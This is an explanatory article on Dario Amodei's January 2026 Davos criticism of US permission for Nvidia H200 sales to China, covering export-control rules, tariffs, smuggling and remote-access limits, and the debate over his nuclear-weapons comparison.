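# Dario Amodei at Davos in January 2026 on AI chip exports to China

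## What Amodei said and what the United States had permitted

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude AI models. He worked at OpenAI before founding Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and he is known for warning about the risks of AI. In January 2026 he attended the World Economic Forum's annual meeting of political leaders, executives and celebrities in Davos, Switzerland, which ran from 19 to 23 January (Axios, *This is crazy*, 2026). In interviews there, he attacked a new US policy that let the chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, and compared it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He also predicted that AI could bring fast economic growth and high unemployment at the same time.

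### The chips and the rule

Training a large AI model means repeatedly adjusting billions of numerical parameters to improve its outputs. The arithmetic is simple, but there is so much of it that developers need thousands of specialised chips working in parallel for weeks or months. Running the finished model for customers takes the same kind of chip. People in the field call this computing power "compute", and Nvidia sells most of the hardware that supplies it. Nvidia's H200 chip went on sale in 2024. By January 2026 it was one generation behind the company's Blackwell chips, though data centres still used it widely.

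Export controls are rules under which a government forbids the export of certain goods or technology to certain countries, or requires a licence first. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. BIS restricted exports of the best data-centre chips to China in October 2022, and a year later it extended the restrictions to the slightly slower versions that Nvidia had designed to stay within the limits. For the H200, the rules amounted to a ban. Companies could still apply for a licence, but *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that officials worked from a presumption of denial, meaning they would refuse unless the applicant persuaded them otherwise.

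The United States had loosened its restrictions in August 2025, when the Trump administration agreed to license the H20, a much weaker Nvidia chip for the Chinese market, in return for 15% of the revenue. On 8 December, according to a legal summary on JD Supra, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and its competitor AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, for a 25% fee to the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security carried this out through a rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January, five days before Amodei spoke.

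The January 2026 permission replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips under two ceilings. The first is a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000. TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. By Nvidia's specifications, the H200 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 990 × 16, or 15,800. AMD's MI325X is just under the limit at about 20,900, while a Blackwell B200 is far over it at about 36,000. The second ceiling limits the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory to 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 reaches 4,800 and the MI325X 6,000.

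A chip under both ceilings still needs a licence, and the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order or use factory capacity that would otherwise produce equal or better chips for American users. The total processing performance of a product shipped to China and Macau also may not exceed half of what US customers have received of that product between its first shipment and the date of the application. If American buyers had taken a million H200s, half a million could go to China. Because the count starts at launch, exporters can send more of a chip that has already sold well in the United States.

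BIS excluded military and military-intelligence users, anyone working on nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and companies on certain US blacklists, but it published no list of approved buyers. The excluded parties also may not use the chips remotely by renting time on them over a network. The exporter has to submit the customer's screening procedures, describe the physical security of the site, and give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other places, including North Korea. A laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal must test every shipment on US soil, though it may test a sample from each batch. Apart from the laboratory tests, much of this depends on what the exporter certifies and what the Chinese customer has told the exporter, though BIS promised to check the certifications routinely.

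The relaxed rule covers only chips shipped from the United States for users inside China or Macau. Shipments to China from a third country still face a presumption of denial. Sales to a Chinese company's data centre abroad do too, so on paper a Chinese firm can get an H200 more easily in Beijing than in Malaysia.

Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, but the rule requires any bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, which allows Washington to collect its 25% as an import duty. On 14 January Trump signed a proclamation, published in the Federal Register as *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), that put a 25% duty on imports of certain advanced chips. It exempts chips for American data centres, research, startups, public agencies and several other domestic uses, but not chips bound for China. It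 also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can often claim when they re-export goods. No clause of the proclamation mentions China, but *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232* (Clifford, 2026), published by Bloomberg Law the same day, described the tariff as part of the Nvidia deal.

The arrangement is legally an import duty on the value of the chips, though some news reports, including one by SiliconANGLE (2026), described it as a 25% cut of Nvidia's revenue from the sales. The government probably used an import duty because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

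Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler made the administration's case in a Bureau of Industry and Security press release, arguing that controlled sales of the H200 "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

### The interviews

Amodei gave three solo interviews in Davos. On Tuesday 20 January he spoke for 25 minutes with John Micklethwait, Bloomberg's editor-in-chief; a photo caption in Fortune (2026) places him at Bloomberg House that day. Emma Tucker, editor-in-chief of The Wall Street Journal, interviewed him the same day at Journal House, the newspaper's venue. On 22 January CNBC published a 13-minute conversation with Joe Kernen, Becky Quick and Andrew Ross Sorkin. According to the episode description in Metacast's *Davos 2026* (2026), they discussed the AI race and Anthropic's business customers, who account for about 80% of its business. Amodei also shared a stage with Demis Hassabis,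 the head of Google DeepMind, in a session called "The Day After AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks).

The remark that made the news came from the Bloomberg interview, which Stellar Moments' *Dario Amodei on the Exponential That's About to Zoom Past Us* (2026) summarizes from the recording. Micklethwait asked whether China had fallen behind in AI, and Amodei answered that Chinese models had never really caught up. He thought DeepSeek, the Chinese company that had startled the industry a year earlier, had heavily tuned its models to published benchmarks, which he considered easy to do. Anthropic competed with Google and OpenAI for business customers, he said, and he had "almost never lost a deal to a Chinese model".

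He then pointed out that the chief executives of Chinese AI companies say publicly that the chip embargo is what holds them back. He argued that because the United States was many years ahead of China in making chips, "it would be a big mistake to ship these chips". His conditional wording fits the rules at the time, since exporters could now apply for licences but still needed one for each sale.

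His reason was national security. Amodei often describes the AI he expects as a "country of geniuses in a data center". He asked Micklethwait to picture as many as 100 million people, each smarter than any Nobel Prize winner, controlled by one country or another. "I think this is crazy," he said of the chip sales, and made the comparison with North Korea.

Micklethwait pressed Amodei on whether David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, was "basically arming the Chinese". Amodei would not blame anyone by name and said only that the policy was "not well-advised".

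### What he said, and where

The comparison itself is undisputed, but reports differ on how Amodei's sentence ended. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026) quotes "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" and stops there. TechCrunch printed a longer version in which Boeing made the casings, with "bragging" in square brackets, which usually means an editor supplied or changed the word. TechRadar's *'I think it's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea'* quotes "bragging that Boeing made the casings" without brackets. The transcription in PC Gamer's *'I think this is crazy'* keeps Amodei's hesitations and ends with "and, you know, bragging", without mentioning Boeing.

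PC Gamer most likely cut the sentence short, since "bragging" needs an object and the casings would supply one. A mix-up is also possible, because Amodei mentioned Boeing in his session with Hassabis. The moderator, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, raised the administration's argument that selling chips ties buyers to American supply chains. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Amodei replied that this might be sound reasoning for telecoms equipment, then asked whether the country would sell nuclear weapons to North Korea because Boeing made a profit on it and Americans could say, "these cases were made by Boeing. The US is winning." He was mocking the idea that American hardware in foreign data centres counts as a victory whatever it is used for. The short version of the Bloomberg remark is the safe one to quote.

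Amodei made the comparison in both the joint session and the Bloomberg interview, so reports that place it in the session are correct. Analytics India Magazine reported it as part of the session and then quoted from the interview.

Storyboard18's *Anthropic CEO criticises Nvidia and US administration at Davos* misreports Amodei in a way that weakens his argument. It says he questioned claims by "chip industry leaders" that export restrictions hold them back. In fact, Chinese AI companies had admitted that the restrictions held them back, and Amodei cited this as evidence that the controls worked. TechRadar wrote that he had not named China explicitly, but SiliconANGLE and PC Gamer both quote him saying "We are many years ahead of China".

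The Journal interview does not mention nuclear weapons, but in it Amodei explained his fears more fully. In the machine transcript that Chiang published in *Read With Me*, Tucker asked whether the pressure to keep ahead of China had compromised Anthropic's safety principles. Amodei answered that his position on China was "not about competition". He said he objected to autocracy as a form of government, not to any particular country or its people. He feared that AI would suit autocracies unusually well, and he listed propaganda written for each individual, the power to break into any computer system, surveillance that finds dissent everywhere, and enough drones to pursue each person separately. He said that selling the chips would affect who came out ahead more than any other step. "We don't need to fight them," he said, adding that it was enough not to sell them the chips.

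He had given much the same warning at Davos in January 2025, when he spoke of "1984 scenarios, or worse" if authoritarian governments gained the upper hand in AI. The ban was still in force then, so he was supporting US policy, but a year later he was attacking the government's decision.

Amodei was also attacking a business partner, which surprised people. In November 2025, two months before Davos, Nvidia had agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and the companies announced a "deep technology partnership". (TechRadar's report that Nvidia had already invested more than $10 billion is mistaken; $10 billion was the upper limit.) Anthropic runs its models in data centres belonging to Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and Nvidia supplies processors for all of them, according to The American Bazaar. Anthropic does not depend on Nvidia alone, but it would struggle without Nvidia's chips.

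Anthropic and Nvidia had already clashed in May 2025, when Anthropic raised concerns about chips being smuggled into China and Nvidia publicly hit back. PC Gamer attributed the Davos remarks to commercial self-interest, arguing that Anthropic wants to keep chips away from competitors and presents this as a security concern because nobody sympathises with a company worried about its revenue. Anthropic does stand to gain if Chinese developers stay short of compute. But Amodei had just told Micklethwait that he hardly ever lost a customer to them, and he was publicly criticising a supplier whose chips Anthropic needed and whose money it had agreed to take.

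## Would selling the chips help China catch up?

In arguing against the sales, Amodei assumes that a shortage of chips holds Chinese AI companies back, that the United States is years ahead in chips, that a chip one generation old is still powerful, and that refusing to sell preserves the American lead. Someone who shares his fear of AI controlled by the Chinese government could still reject the policy if one of these assumptions were false. Events in 2026 cast the most doubt on the last assumption.

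### Are Chinese companies short of chips?

Amodei told Micklethwait that the heads of Chinese AI companies themselves blame the embargo, and several have. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Ten days before Amodei spoke, Justin Lin, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American labs could put enormous compute into research on future models, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at no more than 20%. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model knew less about the world than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute.

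Liang and Lin had reasons to stress the shortage, since their companies wanted to buy American chips and a lack of hardware is a more comfortable excuse than a lack of skill. But Chinese companies kept trying to buy Nvidia's chips in 2026 after their government discouraged it, which suggests they needed them.

Chinese models have become good despite the limits on chip exports, which is a problem for Amodei's argument. In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. On 3 December it led all open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The best closed American models are still some months ahead, but that is a small gap for an industry that supposedly lacks the chips it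 needs.

Amodei's explanation in January was that Chinese developers tune their models to published benchmarks. A high place on an index built from benchmarks can't show whether he is right. Customers' choices are better evidence, and they seem to weaken his claim that Anthropic had "almost never lost a deal to a Chinese model". On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, among them Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the companies chose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. Amodei may well have described his own sales accurately and still missed much of the competition, because a company that downloads a free model may never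 ask Anthropic for a bid, and Anthropic would then have no lost deal to count.

None of this proves that Chinese developers have enough compute. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training their models on millions of Claude's answers. This technique, called distillation, lets a developer copy some of a stronger model's abilities with much less compute than it took to create them. Chinese developers have also used American chips in other countries. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 3 December, the chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were renting advanced chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If so, the quality of Chinese models partly reflects American hardware. That would support Amodei's view that chips matter, though it also means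 Chinese developers were getting around the controls.

### How far ahead is the United States?

"We are many years ahead of China," Amodei said, describing a lead that the United States shares with several allies. Nvidia designs the H200 in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures it. TSMC prints the finest circuits with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build, and South Korean companies supply most of the fast memory that sits beside the processor. American companies lead in chip design and make much of the other factory equipment. The lead lasts only while these allies keep similar restrictions and Taiwan's factories keep running.

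China is weakest in manufacturing. Huawei, the telecoms company that has become Nvidia's main Chinese rival, designs capable AI chips under the name Ascend. It relies on the Chinese manufacturer SMIC to produce them, and SMIC cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Huawei's roadmap, published in September 2025, shows the effect. The Ascend 950 chips scheduled for 2026 perform about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 8,000, about half that of the H200. Huawei expects to double this with the Ascend 960 at the end of 2027, which would roughly match the H200, a chip Nvidia put on sale in 2024. By that measure the US is years ahead, though Amodei's "many" somewhat overstates the lead.

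Comparing single chips somewhat overstates Nvidia's lead, because AI developers buy whole systems. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 of its older Ascend 910C chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, calculated in 2025 that it could do more arithmetic than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system while using about four times the electricity. China has plenty of electricity but too few chips to fill many such systems. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. Each has a TPP of about 12,500, so the year's output would equal about 475,000 H200s. American exporters could therefore add a great deal to China's supply by selling it hundreds of thousands of H200s.

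### How powerful is an older chip?

A limit that BIS set in November 2026 helps put the H200's computing power in perspective. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Morrison Foerster, a data centre can provide Chinese companies with up to 12,000,000 TPP of computing power before the exporter of its chips needs a licence for that use. Dividing this limit by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips that would reach it.

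| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) | Chips needed to reach 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 4,000 | about 5,070 |
| H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | about 760 |
| Blackwell B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | about 330 |

By this measure, an H200 has nearly seven times the performance of the H20, the best Nvidia chip that China could legally buy in 2025, and a little under half that of a B200. A buyer can make up the difference by using more chips, since 100,000 H200s perform about as well as 44,000 B200s. Based on the chips' rated power, the H200s would use around 60% more electricity, not counting the extra networking.

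DeepSeek trained V3, the basis of its R1 model, on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips in about two months. The H800 does AI arithmetic at the same speed as the H200, so 760 H200s could repeat the work in about five months. The leading developers use far more compute now, but BIS evidently regards a cluster of 760 as worth controlling.

TPP is an imperfect measure because it counts arithmetic, which matters most in training, while the speed at which a chip generates text for users often depends on how fast it gets data from memory. The H20's memory is almost as fast as the H200's, so the H200's advantage in generating text is much smaller than the sevenfold difference in TPP. The H200 is also two generations behind, as Nvidia announced in November 2026 that it had shipped Vera Rubin, the successor to Blackwell. Still, a developer with too few chips has little reason to turn down the H200, whose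 TPP is about a quarter higher than that of Huawei's 910C.

### The case for selling

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, thinks a refusal to sell would help China more than the chips would. He argues that if American suppliers leave, Huawei gets a home market with no foreign competition. It can use the revenue to improve its chips, reach the scale that brings down costs, and get Chinese programmers used to its software instead of Nvidia's. Then it can sell the chips and software abroad. In prepared remarks for House investigators on 1 December 2026, quoted in EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026), Huang warned against repeating "the same mistake we made with 5G". The United States had no large maker of mobile network equipment when 5G arrived. Huawei, which had grown large at home, sold its equipment around the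 world, and Washington then spent years persuading allies to remove it.

Huang has long made this argument. In May 2025 he valued the Chinese market at $50 billion and complained that it was "effectively closed to US industry". In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country" (Technopolis News, *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit*, 2026). But in his December statement he accepted that national security must determine which sales the government permits (Curi, *Willful blindness*, 2026).

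David Sacks, at the White House, made a similar case. He wanted Chinese developers to depend on American technology, and he feared that closing the Chinese market to American chips would give Huawei the sales it needed to compete worldwide. Such dependence is plausible because Nvidia's lead rests partly on software that programmers have spent years learning. It would also leave China vulnerable if Washington later cut off the supply.

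The answer depends largely on whether Huawei is short of customers or factories. If it already sells every chip that SMIC can make, a ban on Nvidia brings it few extra sales for now, and each H200 that reaches China adds to the country's total computing power. If it has spare capacity, each H200 may replace a Huawei Ascend chip. China's shortage of compute suggests that factories are the constraint, at least for now. Huang's argument is stronger over ten years, because guaranteed demand gives investors a reason to build factories.

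The argument also requires Beijing to let Chinese companies become dependent. Sacks himself told Bloomberg in December 2025 that China was rejecting the H200 because it wanted independence in semiconductors.

### Beijing restricts the H200

The January permission led to almost no trade in the first half of 2026. In mid-July Under Secretary Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). In the quarter ending 26 July, H200 shipments to customers based in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. According to EconoTimes, Nvidia told investors that Chinese restrictions had kept it from selling all the H200s it had American licences for, and it took a $0.4 billion charge on them.

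China began to let some H200s through in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent, with Beijing approving imports one case at a time. The American licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, so licences of that size for all ten would have covered a million H200s.

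Sales then rose. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. These sales made up about 2.2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion data-centre revenue that quarter. Several large Chinese internet companies had each received around 10,000 H200s, enough to reach the limit in the November rule 13 times.

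AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), also from Reuters, cited two people who said that a far larger number, about 600,000 H200s, were waiting in Hong Kong warehouses for permission to enter the mainland. This is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Spread over 600,000 chips, $2.4 billion would be $4,000 each, a small fraction of what an H200 costs, so either Nvidia had not yet booked most of these chips as sold or the estimate is too high. If the estimate is roughly right, the Chinese government was holding back hundreds of thousands of chips that Washington had already allowed out, since American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China.

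On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips to China and that its forecast included no such sales. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The January policy of case-by-case review appears to remain in force, because Morrison Foerster's list of the main changes in the November rule does not include its repeal. BIS does not publish its decisions on individual licences, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has granted any since Nvidia stopped shipping.

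These events weakened both sides' arguments. Huang warned that an American ban would give Huawei a protected market, but Beijing did much to protect that market while American sales were legal. Amodei warned that the sales would change who came out ahead, but for most of the year there were few sales. Amodei's defenders can reply that Beijing could change its mind at any time, and that chips in Hong Kong are a short drive from the mainland.

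### Smuggled and rented chips

Refusing to sell chips preserves a lead only if buyers can't get them another way. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags*, published by SemiAnalysis, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. An H200 with its share of the server uses about 1.3 kilowatts, so that would be equivalent to roughly a million H200s.

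Their public evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap is innocent, because China records where a product was made and Taiwan records where it was shipped. If a server travels from Taiwan to Malaysia and then to China, China counts it as Taiwanese, while Taiwan counts it as a sale to Malaysia. The category also includes ordinary servers, which anyone may sell to China. But the machines arriving through Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 each, and Nanos and colleagues argue that only AI hardware costs that much.

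They count at least $11 billion of such trade in 2026, over three times what Nvidia earned from licensed sales to China in the two quarters to October. Huang has said that a gigawatt of data centre contains about $35 billion of Nvidia's products, so $11 billion would buy around a third of a gigawatt, much less than the estimated 1.5 gigawatts. The rest of the estimate depends on earlier years and on private data that SemiAnalysis sells to subscribers. The trade figures make large-scale diversion likely, but they do not show who moved the chips or which models the servers contained.

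Prosecutors have proved smaller cases. On 8 December 2025, the day Trump announced the H200 deal, the Justice Department revealed that a Texas company and its owner had pleaded guilty over a scheme to illegally export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips.

Congress is now investigating whether something much larger happened through Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang had an undisclosed relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of spying for China. Jensen Huang resigned in November and returned later that month after President Trump urged Nvidia to reinstate him. Three House chairmen called the matter "a potential breach of our national security" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Jensen Huang and NVIDIA Agree to Appear Before Congress* (2026).

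House members questioned Huang for 12 hours on 1 December. He said that to the best of his knowledge Megaspeed "did not divert chips to China", and that he had not believed Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset. Curi reported that an unnamed top House Republican said afterwards that Huang had "recanted" his earlier position that little or no smuggling took place. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if Huang really did not know the answers to the committee's questions, that was "willful blindness". The transcript may not help much, because Huang answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times, by the committees' count in PBS News' *Nvidia CEO Huang said he did not know or could not recall* (2026). EconoTimes noted that as of 2 December the inquiry had not established any diversion. SemiAnalysis's estimate covers the whole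 market, so it could be right even if Megaspeed did nothing wrong.

Until November a Chinese company could often get round the controls legally, without smuggling, by renting restricted chips in another country, an arrangement known as remote access. BIS announced a rule against this on 15 November, and it took effect on the 19th. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing the work among several buildings, because the capacity of linked data centres is counted together. Operators already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

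The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion, but it exempts American companies operating there. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturers to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that banks have frozen loans for data centres with Chinese tenants. They also point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

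Congress may go further. On 21 January, the day after Amodei's Bloomberg interview, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act, which would let Congress block chip sales to China much as it can block arms sales. Earlier that month, the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over rented computing. That could matter in court, because Morrison Foerster consider some of the agency's claims about past rentals contestable. A third bill, the MATCH Act, would press allies to adopt American restrictions on chipmaking equipment. On 4 December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the remote-access and MATCH bills as upcoming legislation.

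Amodei has widened his own position in the same direction. At Davos he talked about chips, but in a policy statement on 27 July 2026 he wrote, "We should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China." Anthropic also asked for stronger action against smuggling. Adding equipment makes sense if factories limit Huawei, because better machines would let China make its own chips instead of buying or smuggling Nvidia's. In the same statement Amodei denied wanting a ban on open-weight models. Such a ban would have removed some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors and helped its business more directly than any limit on chip sales.

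## The comparison with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea

Amodei suggested that selling AI chips to China is "a bit like" selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Selling the weapons would give a hostile government the power to do enormous harm, and no profit or national pride would make up for that. The seller also could not get the weapons back, though Amodei did not mention this.

Amodei put the comparison in writing six days later in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of about 20,000 words published on 26 January 2026. There he compared selling chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and then "bragging that the missile casings are ...". He later said he had written the essay over the winter break, so he may well have had the line ready before Davos. The essay also opposes selling China chip-making tools and data centres, a position he repeated in his July policy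 statement.

### The country of geniuses

Chips matter so much to Amodei because he expects them to run AI that he likens to a "country of geniuses". In the essay he imagines 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. (At Davos he had said as many as 100 million.) If one country's military controlled this AI and other countries had nothing like it, he wrote, the result would be "similar to a war between humans and mice".

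Amodei had told The Wall Street Journal that AI would suit autocracies, and the essay explains why. A dictator today needs police, soldiers and censors, and there are limits to how cruel most of these people are willing to be. AI would remove those limits, because a few people could run the surveillance, propaganda and drones Amodei had listed in Davos. AI could also identify people who opposed the government but had never said so openly. Amodei worries most about the Chinese Communist Party, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already has a high-tech surveillance state.

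Amodei also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect other countries. A powerful AI might find their submarines or disable the satellites that warn of an attack. It might also let a government take over another country gradually, through surveillance and propaganda, without any clear moment that would justify a nuclear response. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but he thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

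The comparison works only if powerful AI arrives soon. Amodei argues that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will very likely arrive during those years. In February he put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 90%, but ten years may be long enough for China to catch up in chips. In a footnote he concedes that export controls can delay China by only a few years. In another he writes that he would refuse to sell even if powerful AI were much further off, because China will build its own chip industry anyway and imports would help it in the meantime. That is a reasonable case for export controls, but helping a rival's industry is very different from giving that rival a decisive weapon.

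The sales would also be unlikely to give China sole control of such an AI, since American companies have more and newer chips. The sales would more plausibly bring China closer to parity with the United States.

### How far a chip resembles a bomb

On 15 April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put Amodei's remark to Jensen Huang, who called the comparison "lunacy". Patel suggested comparing chips to enriched uranium instead, and Huang called that "a lousy analogy". Their argument covered most of the differences between chips and bombs.

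The plainest difference is that a chip is an input, which does no damage until someone trains or runs a model on it and puts the model to harmful use. Patel accepted this but said that compute "enables a weapon of a kind". His example was Mythos, an Anthropic model that could find security flaws in software. Anthropic had held back its general release so that American companies could use it to repair their systems first. Patel argued that if a Chinese developer with more compute had built such a model earlier, those companies would have lost the chance to do so. Huang answered that the same logic would apply to microprocessors, memory chips and even electricity. But a government can choose which inputs to restrict, and it makes sense to restrict the one that the other country lacks. China has plenty of electricity and too few good chips, so Huang's objection counts against Amodei's wording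 but not against his argument for restricting chips.

A stronger objection to the argument is that chips have civilian uses. A country loses nothing worth having when it refuses to sell North Korea a bomb, whereas Chinese companies use AI chips mainly for ordinary business. Patel told Amodei in February that engaging with China since the 1970s had left more than a billion people better off, and that refusing to sell it chips would hurt both economies to some extent. Amodei replied that democracies could sell China cures for diseases while keeping back the chips and data centres. He also expects powerful AI to make growth so easy that the lost trade will hardly matter, but for anyone who expects less from AI, that loss is a real drawback of the ban.

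The comparison also overlooks quantity, since a single H200 can do very little while a single nuclear weapon can destroy a city. Patel said that any extra compute helps a developer train a better model, and that he was not claiming chips became dangerous at some threshold. Huang accused him of arguing from extremes, as if letting China have any compute meant losing everything. Huang's objection is fair when applied to the nuclear comparison. A government can sensibly set China a quota of chips, as the January rule did by capping shipments at half the American volume, but no government would set North Korea a quota of warheads. Amodei could still object that the cap is far too high, since it could allow hundreds of thousands of chips.

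Another objection to the comparison is that a maintained warhead can stay in service for decades, while an H200 will be badly outdated within a few years. If the US government regrets the sales, it can stop them and wait for the chips it has already allowed through to lose their value. But Chinese companies can indefinitely copy the models they train on those chips, and a chip that stays useful for four years lasts through the whole of Amodei's critical period. The objection therefore works only for people who expect that period to come later or not at all.

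Finally, China already has nuclear weapons, AI chips and capable models, a point Huang relied on heavily. NDTV quotes him saying that Anthropic trained Mythos on "a fairly mundane amount" of computing capacity, which he said China had in abundance. But North Korea has had nuclear weapons since at least 2006, and nobody thinks that selling it more would be safe, so the useful question is how much chip sales would add to what China has. Patel cited estimates that China could produce about a tenth as much computing power as the United States, and asked why Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips if they had enough. Huang said the chips were better, mainly because they were easier to program. Eventually he said, "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" He thought the benefit of having the world's developers build on American technology outweighed the drawbacks.

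### Closer comparisons

AI chips are more like centrifuges for enriching uranium than like nuclear weapons. A centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, with further enrichment, material for a weapon, just as a chip can serve a shopping site or a military laboratory. The countries that own enrichment technology seldom export it, preferring to sell finished fuel, which the buyer uses under international inspection. The equivalent for AI would be to keep the chips and sell China supervised computing time, although the United States restricted large-scale renting in November. Supervision would also be harder, because inspectors can measure how far uranium has been enriched but have no comparable test for what a data centre is doing.

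The trade in jet engines supports the case for selling chips. American manufacturers supply engines for Chinese airliners, including the C919, while US law keeps military engines out of China. In 2025 the US government suspended some airliner engine sales for several weeks during a trade dispute, which showed how a seller can use a buyer's dependence. David Sacks hoped for a similar dependence on American AI technology. But the use of a chip is harder to track than that of an airliner engine, because a company can switch a chip from advertising to weapons research without moving it.

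The closest precedent is probably US control of supercomputer exports. In the 1980s India wanted a Cray supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. The United States feared that Indian scientists would use it for nuclear weapons research, and agreed to sell only a less powerful model with conditions on its use. India then started its own programme, which produced the PARAM 8000 in 1991. In the 1990s the United States limited computer exports by processing speed and raised the limits as ordinary computers improved.

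The January 2026 permission takes almost the same approach. It sets a performance ceiling, allows older products below it and places conditions on the buyer. The Indian case also partly supports Huang's warning that refusals encourage local competitors, although India never seriously rivaled American computer makers. If AI chips are like supercomputers, the January policy looks fairly normal, and Amodei needs his "country of geniuses" argument to show why the usual approach is no longer safe.

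### Would two AI powers be safer than one?

Some people might welcome the sales if they would bring China closer to parity. Nuclear deterrence rests on each side being able to destroy the other, and a world where one country has overwhelming AI could be more dangerous than one where two countries check each other. In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel asked why the United States and China should not both have a country of geniuses.

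Amodei said that if AI favours the attacker, either side could easily destroy everything. He argued that deterrence could also fail because neither side would know whose AI would win. Two governments that each believed they had a 90% chance of winning would be much more likely to fight than two that both knew they would lose. Even a stable balance, he said, could leave half the world under a dictatorship that its people could not remove.

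Patel objected that this was an argument against letting AI spread anywhere. Amodei agreed that it would spread eventually, but said that "the initial conditions matter". He expects governments to negotiate, openly or not, over how the world should live with powerful AI, and he wants democracies to have "the stronger hand" when they do. He said he did not want one country to simply take charge.

His point about uncertain odds is a good reason to fear parity, but a widening American lead is also dangerous, because a government that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still had a chance. Amodei did not address this in his answer. He does take the danger of American dominance seriously. In the essay, he warns that democratic governments could turn drones and surveillance on their own people, and he names AI companies, implicitly including his own, as another possible threat.

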